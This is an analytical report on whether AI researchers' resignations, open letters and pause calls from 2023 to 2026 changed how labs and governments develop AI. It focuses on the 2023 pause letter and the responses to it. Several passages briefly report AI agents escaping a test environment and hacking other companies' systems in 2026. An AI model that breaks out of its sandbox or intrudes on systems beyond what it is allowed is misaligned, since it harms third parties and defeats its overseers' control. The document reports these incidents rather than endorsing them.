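# Have Resignations, Open Letters and Pause Calls by AI Researchers Changed How AI Is Developed?

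## What was asked for, and how to tell whether it had an effect

Since 2023, people who build and study artificial intelligence have repeatedly protested in public against how companies develop it. Some resigned and said why, and others signed open letters, a few of which asked for a halt to the training of the most powerful systems. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best known of these, came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, and had 27,565 signatures within about six weeks. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a joint statement about the speed of AI development. Over the same years, companies wrote safety policies, governments set up AI safety institutes, and in the summer of 2026 two of the leading companies temporarily stopped some of their training. Much of this came after protests,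 but it is harder to say how much of it they caused.

### What a pause would stop

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Their main work is the training run, the computing job in which a model learns, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Much of the post-training that follows is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. Staff test the model along the way and often use it inside the company before releasing it to customers.

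A pause (or moratorium) can cover any one of these activities while the others continue, so a lab can truthfully report a pause while still training some models. When the signatories of March 2023 asked labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, most readers would have thought of pretraining, since bigger pretraining runs were then the main route to a better model. Gains now come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment. The halt that OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covered two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, while smaller-scale training continued.

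A lab that pauses mainly loses its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) mathematically models a lab that chooses its own speed. In the model, research capacity builds up as $e^{\gamma t}-1$, where $t$ is time in months and $\gamma$ is the growth rate, so a pause of $\delta$ months that starts in month $z$ forgoes $e^{\gamma(z+\delta)}-e^{\gamma z}$ of capacity. A pause of the same length forgoes more capacity the later it starts. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which lets the lab make up part of the delay afterwards, but its next milestone still arrives $\delta$ months late.

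In the same model, timing also matters for safety. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the lab's exposure, the running total of risk, but reduces later exposure by 0.201. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises total risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that risk rises only in proportion to the speed of development. If risk rises more steeply than that, a rush to catch up after the pause could cancel the benefit.

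*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another modelling paper, estimates how long a leader could pause alone before a rival six months behind overtook it. The estimate is 12 months, or 11.9 if the period of rapid AI-driven progress lasts twice as long. The modellers fixed the rival's lag and its 12-month catch-up time in advance, so the figure is closer to an assumption than a finding, and its stability is less impressive than it looks.

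People involved in the AI race describe the same bind. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that competition pushes every company and every country not to slow down alone (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Money is also at stake. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

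### Kinds of protest and their targets

A worker who objects to an employer's conduct can leave, or can stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice, and *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) used the terms to analyse activism by AI researchers between 2013 and 2019. An open letter is voice, while a resignation with a public statement is both exit and voice, since the company loses a worker and also has to answer the worker's account of it. A call for a pause is defined by what it demands, and it can be made in a letter, a resignation statement or a campaign for a law.

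Belfield credits the researchers' early successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power, meaning the ability to harm the other side if it doesn't agree. Skilled AI researchers were scarce and expensive, so employers had reason to listen. This explanation fits staff much better than outsiders. Of the prominent signatories the Future of Life Institute listed under the 2023 letter, three gave DeepMind as their employer and none gave OpenAI or Anthropic. Most were professors, founders and heads of nonprofits. The explanation may also become outdated, because a lab will have less to fear from a researcher who walks out if AI systems take over more of the research.

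Who a demand is addressed to matters as much as the form it takes. A single company can meet a demand by its own decision. When 3,000 Google employees opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a US military AI project, in April 2018, Google's management could end that work alone. A demand on all companies depends on each believing that the others will comply, which is why the 2023 signatories wanted their pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". A demand on governments requires a law, an order or a treaty, and someone to enforce it.

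*Measuring the Machine* (2026) relays the objection that some of the main signatories of the 2023 letters ran AI companies and could have paused by themselves. The objection is weaker than it might be, because *Measuring the Machine* counts two texts as "pause letters", and the one that the heads of the largest labs signed, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, did not call for a pause. The objection comes up again in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July statement. In September, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts, he also made his own proposal for coordination among labs.

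The main episodes, with the forerunner at Google, are these.

| Date | Episode | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google staff letter on Project Maven | Google | Stop work on the military project |
| 22 March 2023 | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | All labs; failing them, governments | Halt training above the level of GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | The public | No set demand; a warning about AI's dangers |
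| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | Nobody named | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| May 2024 | Safety researchers resign from OpenAI | OpenAI | Give safety work more weight |
| June 2024 | "A Right to Warn", by current and former lab staff | All frontier labs | Let staff voice concerns about risk without retaliation |
| September 2024 | Lab employees' letter on a California AI safety bill | The state's governor | Sign the bill |
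| April 2025 | Letter on OpenAI's restructuring, former staff among the signatories | Two state attorneys general | Keep the company under nonprofit control |
| 22 October 2025 | "Statement on Superintelligence" | Nobody named; only governments could enforce it | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff letter on military use | Their own employers | Refuse mass domestic surveillance and autonomous killing |
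| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | The US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic and the public | A warning against racing to self-improving superintelligence |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei's proposal | Other labs and governments | Embedded evaluators and coordinated capability checkpoints |

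"Pacing" in the July 2026 title means controlling the speed of frontier AI development across companies, without necessarily stopping it. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

### The test

*Methods, movements, and outcomes* (2000), a survey of research on what protest movements achieve, says that researchers must define the outcome and defend the claim that the movement caused it. These tasks require separate steps.

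The first step is to compare what a statement asked for with what happened. This requires the statement's exact wording, which press summaries blur. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) presented the October 2025 text as a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence, a looser term and a lower bar than superintelligence. The sentence that the conservative group Turning Point USA quoted from the text calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The July 2026 statement is also easy to misread. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that its signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that time. A lab's decision to pause the next week would therefore not have met their request,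 though a US government programme on verification might.

The second step is attribution, which means judging how far a protest, rather than some other cause, produced a change that followed it. The standard in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) is that the change would not have appeared without the movement or its actions. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the 2023 letter, so the judgement has to rest on four questions.

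1. Did the change follow the protest? If the decision came first, the matter is closed. If it came afterwards, little follows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) moves from the expert alarm of 2023 to the government institutions that came later, and infers that fear of losing control of AI drives state policy. That may be right, but the sequence alone cannot show it.

2. Did the decision-makers say why they acted? Amenta and colleagues look for documents, testimony and memoirs showing that a movement changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal or the speed of its implementation. Such statements need care. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August 2026, a security incident and the hacking ability of a coming model, and mentioned no letter. Nolan wrote that the labs paused "partly in response" to the concern among staff, in a sentence that cites nobody. Companies have some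 reason to present a concession as their own good judgement, so OpenAI's silence about the letter is evidence against its influence, though not proof.

3. Was there a rival cause? Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, uses the case of Shell, which in 1995 planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Greenpeace called a boycott, sales fell, and Shell gave up the plan. Even here, Giugni argues, one cannot rule out beforehand that a third party, a politician for example, changed the company's mind. The AI cases are murkier. A week before the July 2026 statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

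4. Did comparable companies, without the protest or without the rival cause, act differently? A company that had the incident but no protest shows what an incident does alone, and a company with only the protest shows the reverse. Anthropic does not help much with the summer of 2026. It was the second lab to disclose a training pause, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported, but it had both signatories and incidents of its own. A lab with signatories and no incident would be more informative.

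The fourth question is in principle the strongest test, but it is the least useful in practice because there are only a handful of frontier labs, they watch each other, and an open letter to all of them leaves no unaffected company for comparison. Conclusions will therefore usually depend on the second and third questions. Even where another cause would have been enough to produce a decision, a protest can still have changed its date or form, and it then deserves part of the credit.

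This literature's findings about which tactics work may not apply to AI researchers, although its methods seem to. Amenta and colleagues define political movements as efforts to mobilise ordinary citizens who lack power, and they leave out interest groups of business and professional people. Well-paid researchers with access to chief executives are a different sort of protester from those ordinary citizens.

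### Where an effect can show

A single verdict of success or failure cannot show that some of an open letter's requests were met and others were not. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) coded 43 public disputes over AI. It classed the March 2023 letter as "symbolic or no outcome" and the Project Maven protest as ending in abandonment and institutional change. This scheme works well for a dispute over one system or contract, but the 2023 signatories made several requests, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

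An effect could appear in four places, which are worth checking separately. The first is the pace of training, meaning whether a lab delayed, shrank or cancelled a run, and which stage of it was affected. The second is safety practice, meaning what staff do day to day, such as testing, monitoring and securing models. Safety practice can change without affecting the pace of training, or it can slow training as a side effect. OpenAI reported that its tighter security in 2026 had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

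The third place is company rules and contracts. These include safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards. Some frameworks contain conditional pause pledges, which are promises to stop training or release if the safeguards are not ready. The category also includes non-disparagement agreements, which forbid a person to criticise a company, and the terms on which a lab sells to the military. Changes to these are the easiest to document because readers can compare the texts before and after, but that comparison doesn't show whether anyone obeys them. The last place is public policy, from an item on a minister's agenda to a law in force.

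A failed demand can still have effects. Amenta and colleagues divide policymaking into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the law and carrying it out, and report that protest has the most influence on the first stage. Signatories who ask for a moratorium and don't get one may still have made it normal for officials to discuss one. They may also provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that growing concern may shift the discourse without a matching shift in policy.

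The opposite error is to credit a letter with everything that came after it. People can get what a movement wanted for reasons unrelated to the movement, which Amenta and colleagues list among the problems with counting successes. With AI, the main alternative explanation is a common cause. A startling new model or a security breach may alarm researchers, who write a letter, and also executives and ministers, who might have acted without one. Because a letter takes less time to publish than a policy takes to draft, the letter will tend to come first even if it changed nothing.

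## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Some news reports described its demand too broadly. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* described a call for "a pause on AI research", although the signatories had written that they did not want a pause on AI development in general.

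| Point | Request |
|---|---|
| Who should pause | "All AI labs" |
| What should stop | The training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| For how long | At least six months, starting immediately |
| How outsiders would know | The pause should be public and verifiable |
| If labs do not act quickly | Governments should "institute a moratorium" |
| Safety work during the pause | Labs and independent experts write shared safety protocols, which outside experts audit, so that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" |
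| Other research during the pause | Make existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust |
| Policy work in parallel | Regulators for AI, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarking of AI output, auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption |

The signatories did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), posted on 31 March, suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run, so that a pause could cover runs above some threshold. It gave no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took. Outsiders would also have needed a way to track activity at large computing facilities. The signatories wanted governments and labs to develop such tracking during the pause, so the pause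 would have had to start before anyone could verify it.

The letter also left open when the pause would end. Six months was the minimum, and developers were to build more powerful systems only once people could be confident that the risks were manageable, but the letter included no test for judging this. The organisers conceded that their wider list of reforms would take longer than six months.

The letter quotes OpenAI, which had written in February that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced labs to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

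The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several nonprofits and two well-known AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The other signatories first saw it when the institute invited them to sign. On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. By September the institute's count was "more than 30,000". Some accounts give 50,000 within two months, which conflicts with the institute's count and may include unverified names.

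The organisers had trouble verifying signatures at first. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relays a report that the fake signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and China's president, Xi Jinping. The organisers said that the letter had spread on social media before its planned release and that people had maliciously added names. They then tightened their checks.

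### What the labs did in the next six months

No frontier lab announced a pause. A year later, the institute's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that "if anything they have sped up", and pointed to vast investment in training infrastructure. But the letter had asked labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a general acceleration does not show whether any particular lab went against that request.

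On 13 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question about the letter while speaking by video to an event at MIT. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023), he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect but agreed with parts of it, and added that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that he told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, and told an audience in India in June that the company was "nowhere close".

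If these statements were accurate, OpenAI went the six months the signatories had asked for, and some weeks more, without training the model that worried them most. It is hard to call this a pause, though, because Altman was describing an existing plan and OpenAI did not have to stop anything. He also made no commitment about models with other names.

Altman did not give the letter as a reason, either. In June he said that OpenAI still needed new ideas for GPT-5 and had a lot of work to do first, including safety audits. In the week of the MIT event, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported his view that the era of giant models was over, which would by itself make a larger training run less urgent. The Decoder also suggested a commercial reason, that OpenAI was busy connecting GPT-4 to the web and to other software and had little need to hurry its successor.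 Because several other explanations would each be enough, and there is no testimony that the letter was the reason, it probably did not cause OpenAI to hold off. It did lead Altman to disclose the plan, since he did so in answer to a question about the letter.

*Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had declined to commit to a pause in a podcast interview published on 31 March. By May, Google's newly formed DeepMind group was developing Gemini, and The Decoder expected it to be Google's most powerful system to date when it arrived later in the year. Of the large labs, Google therefore seems the most likely to have trained a model of the kind the letter asked labs not to train within the six months, but it did not publish the dates or sizes of its training runs.

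Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 over the same period. Hurst, in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, cites these releases as evidence that the major players did not stop. They show that competition continued, but neither release broke the letter's terms, which covered the training, not the release, of models more powerful than GPT-4. Few people rated either model above GPT-4.

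Peter Reiner, a University of British Columbia professor who signed the letter, thought it had given companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had moved more slowly than they otherwise would have, but said it was impossible to know. Nobody has pointed to a training run that a lab delayed or shrank because of the letter.

### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk signed the letter while setting up xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. He appears to have incorporated the company before signing. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, a Nevada filing dated 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter, lists him as the sole director of X.AI. Accounts often give the opposite order. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live report from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, says he signed shortly before he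 incorporated xAI. In April 2023, Silicon Republic relayed reports that he had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training, and was seeking investors.

At the trial, the opposing lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed the company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told his lawyers that, despite the risks he described, he was creating a company in "the exact same space" (Fortune, 2026).

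Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, suggested in 2023 that Musk and others wanted a pause so that they could catch up. Hoffman had an interest of his own, as a co-founder of the AI developer Inflection. Still, the pause would have allowed what he described, because a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 restricts only the companies that have reached it. A newcomer could have kept training models up to that level. The organisers answered that six months is too short for others to catch up, which is plausible for a company starting with no model at all.

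xAI did not breach the letter, because it was not training a model more powerful than GPT-4 and so had nothing to pause. But its founding does show that Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, did not think signing obliged him to stay out of the race to build advanced AI. It is much weaker evidence of what the professors who made up most of the early list thought.

### What the signatories expected

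Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), surveyed some of those professors that spring for a course paper, *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory from MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 responses, and they spoke with 21 of the respondents. The rest filled in one of two short forms, which asked separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

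Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. Some did not support the text either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

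It is harder to say how many wanted a pause. Reiner thought it would be wise to step back, and the software developer Simon Mendelsohn said a slowdown would give people more time to prepare. James Koppel went further than the letter and considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop, but Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop its work. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and none thought the free market could be fully trusted with it.

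They signed mostly to get other people's attention. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down in a race that no company could leave on its own. Others hoped to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. A third group wanted the public to take notice. Overall, most worried about misinformation, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears.

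The sample is small, and the students describe it as biased. It over-represents MIT and includes only signatories who chose to reply. They also responded after the labs had declined to pause, so they may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been. Even so, the study covers the people whose opinions matter most here, because early expert signatories gave the letter much of its credibility.

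Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, described his own expectations in similar terms. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he said in September 2023 (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). His main goal, he said, had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. The organisers had a different emphasis in their FAQ of 31 March, where "the central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and use the time to coordinate. The two statements are compatible, since Tegmark could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but the goal he described in September made success much easier to claim.

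Some independent evidence supports his version. Pichai said in his March interview that he thought the organisers had meant the letter as "a conversation starter", and the student interviews also predate Tegmark's remark. Raising the alarm was therefore probably a real aim from the start. But a company has less reason to take a demand seriously if it believes the people making it do not expect it to comply.

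### The critics and the organisers' replies

The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cites. The first item in its notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a reply published on 31 March, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

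Critics who called the letter hype argued that a warning about a product's immense power also advertises the product. The letter's notes lend this some support. They show that in saying AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the signatories were repeating an assessment by OpenAI, which sold the product, and Microsoft, its main backer. The notes cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper by Microsoft researchers.

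The organisers replied that systems were already competitive with people at many tasks, that several labs had made general human-level AI their stated goal, and that no law of nature ruled it out. They added that even readers who thought this was hype should worry, because people could already misuse existing systems. Progress since 2023 has supported the organisers' view of AI capabilities. The four critics wrote of "imagined" digital minds, a word that is hard to defend after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026. The point about advertising still holds, since an accurate warning can also help sales, but neither side measured whether this one did.

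The four authors also objected that the letter distracted from existing harms. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute DAIR, calls these harms "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. The four argue that talk of future machine minds lets those companies avoid responsibility, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In the passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they call the Future of Life Institute "longtermist", meaning that it gives great weight to the distant future, and say they are "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had supported it.

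The organisers answered that the two sets of concerns are not mutually exclusive. They said they also cared about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, and pointed to their support for the EU's AI Act, then a draft general law on AI. This is a fair answer for individuals, who can care about both, but less so for a legislature, which has limited time. The debate that followed is more informative. By September, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, discussion was focusing intensely on the social, political and economic risks of generative AI. That is the opposite of what the critics feared, although a journalist's impression is weak evidence. The student interviews also show that many signatories shared the critics' worries and would have liked the letter to give those worries more space.

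Asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai said that this would achieve little if others carried on, and that there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". The strongest form of this practical objection is that an unverifiable pause would penalise whoever observed it honestly. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

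The organisers replied that only a handful of companies could train such models and that computation offered a workable measure. Tegmark later added that few companies make the necessary chips, and that the facilities are large enough to "detect from space". But a satellite can show only that a data centre exists and perhaps that it is running, not which model is being trained there. In February 2023, for example, analysts at Morgan Stanley concluded from chip sales that training of GPT-5 had begun. The same claim appeared in an early version of the letter. Altman then denied it, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell who was right. The objection was sound in 2023, but it counts much more against a voluntary pause than against the government moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback. Pichai supported regulation in general terms but did not say why governments should not attempt a moratorium.

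The organisers also had a precedent in the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Biologists had halted some of their own experiments, and the conference then agreed rules under which research could resume. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop, but the biologists were pausing work they controlled, while most of the people who signed the 2023 letter were asking someone else to stop.

Hoffman told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. The organisers had written in March that they believed the labs themselves would like a pause and that a joint commitment would ease the competitive pressure on them. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed also sympathised with developers. The letter shows little of that sympathy, describing the labs as being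 in an "out-of-control race" and their heads as "unelected tech leaders".

### Whether the letter changed the debate

Six months later, the organisers claimed that the letter had changed public debate. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and lists congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings, a stronger draft of the EU law, and polls showing public concern. Tegmark told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter".

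The polls do not show that the letter changed public opinion. Tegmark mentioned a recent one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and the institute reported that 80% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Both figures come from after the letter, and neither Tegmark nor the institute cited a poll from before March 2023 that put the same question to a similar sample. Axios wrote that voters "began to repeatedly express concern" to pollsters, but it gave no earlier figure either. A slowdown was popular by September, but it may have been just as popular in February, before the letter. None of the three compared the volume of press coverage before and after the letter.

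The releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 were an obvious rival cause, since people were already talking about both. Some of the official activity also had separate origins. Italy's privacy regulator gave OpenAI until the end of April to comply with data protection law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act when OpenAI's leading model was GPT-3, and Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, told Hurst that the institute had argued from the start for the law to cover such models. In the same week as the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The group's president also signed the letter, so the complaint is not fully independent evidence, but its timing suggests that concern was already building.

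Better evidence comes from officials' responses to the letter. According to Hurst, it was cited at a US Senate hearing, and the European Parliament formally replied to it. The organisers say that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used it to press member states to move faster on AI ethics. This is specific evidence that the letter influenced what officials discussed, although it does not show that the hearing would not have happened without it. Within about three weeks, the heads of two leading labs also had to say publicly whether they would stop training larger models.

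On this evidence, the letter affected the agenda, mainly by turning general unease into a proposal that people could question executives about. The debate had already begun, and nobody can say how much of the concern in late 2023 would have existed without the letter. Russell thought governments had finally "returned to the office" and read a warning they had ignored for decades. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also signed, was less impressed. "No new laws have passed," he wrote in September, adding that no major company had committed to transparency about its training data.

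## Geoffrey Hinton's departure, the extinction statement and the government response

Geoffrey Hinton, then 75 and a vice president at Google, did not sign the March 2023 letter. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel prize, for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview in which he said he had left Google to speak freely about "the dangers of A.I." He told the newspaper that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, as Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. His age was also part of the reason he left, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

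It is less clear what he wanted. In the interview he said companies should not "scale this up more" until they understood whether they could control it, which sounds like a call for an indefinite halt. Within days, though, he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", and on 5 May he tweeted that development should continue, with "comparable resources" going into safety (Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes both remarks). The statements are consistent if the first describes what companies ought to do and the others what he thought was achievable. He told a conference that week that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China. His one ground for hope was that an AI takeover would be bad for every country, so all of them had a reason to cooperate. By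 Brown's account, he also admitted that he had no simple remedy.

Hinton's closest approach to a demand was his call for "comparable resources", which he did not address to any particular company. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked him for his work and restated the company's commitment to a "responsible approach", but promised no change. The departure put little pressure on Google because Hinton had no grievance against it. It did free one of the field's most respected scientists to campaign, and four weeks later his name was listed first on the next public statement.

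### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a 22-word statement. The signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, as did many of their senior researchers, including Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Bill Gates also signed, along with a US congressman, several professors at Chinese universities and Microsoft's chief technology officer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact to guard against the fake names that had appeared on the pause letter.

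The stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. It did not ask for any particular practice. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, went a little further in the press release, saying it was "not too early to put guardrails in place and set up institutions", but the other signatories had not put their names to that view.

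This probably explains why the lab heads were willing to sign. Sam Altman could endorse the sentence without changing anything OpenAI did, and nobody could later accuse him of breaking a promise. Labs and governments also had nothing to refuse or comply with, so the only outcome worth looking for is whether people in power took the risk more seriously afterwards.

### What governments did in 2023

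In the first week of May, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of several AI companies, including Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai, to discuss safety and possible regulation. In July the administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

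The companies made eight commitments. They would have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and reward people who reported flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

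The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4. The pause letter had wanted training to stop at about that level, but the commitments let companies go further if they took the promised precautions. There was no penalty for failing to take them. Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the pause letter, told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

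The first binding US measure was Executive Order 14110 (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October. It required companies to notify the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share their red-teaming results. They did not need the government's permission to train these models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order set a numerical threshold, whereas the pause letter had only said "more powerful than GPT-4", and it partly met the letter's request for tracking of large computing facilities.

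Two days later, on 1 November, Britain opened a two-day international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said in September that "you can never in one summit change the world", though he hoped to create an "institutional framework" for AI safety. Aguirre had seen the British process as the best chance of "slowing down" AI, and thought it "absolutely critical" that China play a leading role. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on the risks, but they set no limit on training.

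Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models, and the United States announced its own at the summit, but neither institute could block a model's release. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and had an initial budget of $10 million, according to the wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*.

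### How much of this the protests caused

All of these measures came after the pause letter, and all but the May meeting came after the extinction statement, but much of the groundwork was older. NIST had released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks six months before the July commitments, and the White House had announced other AI measures in May, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) points out. The EU had begun work on its AI Act before ChatGPT existed. Daniel mentions that a committee of EU lawmakers agreed "after Musk's letter" to make AI companies disclose their use of copyrighted material, but the letter had not asked for anything about copyright.

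The best evidence for an effect is what officials themselves said, and it favours the extinction statement over the pause letter. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, in the speech where he announced the British institute. Both leaders used it to explain why AI deserved their attention, but neither said that it had changed their minds. The White House, in the opening of its July fact sheet, presented the commitments as a continuation of work it had been doing "since taking office".

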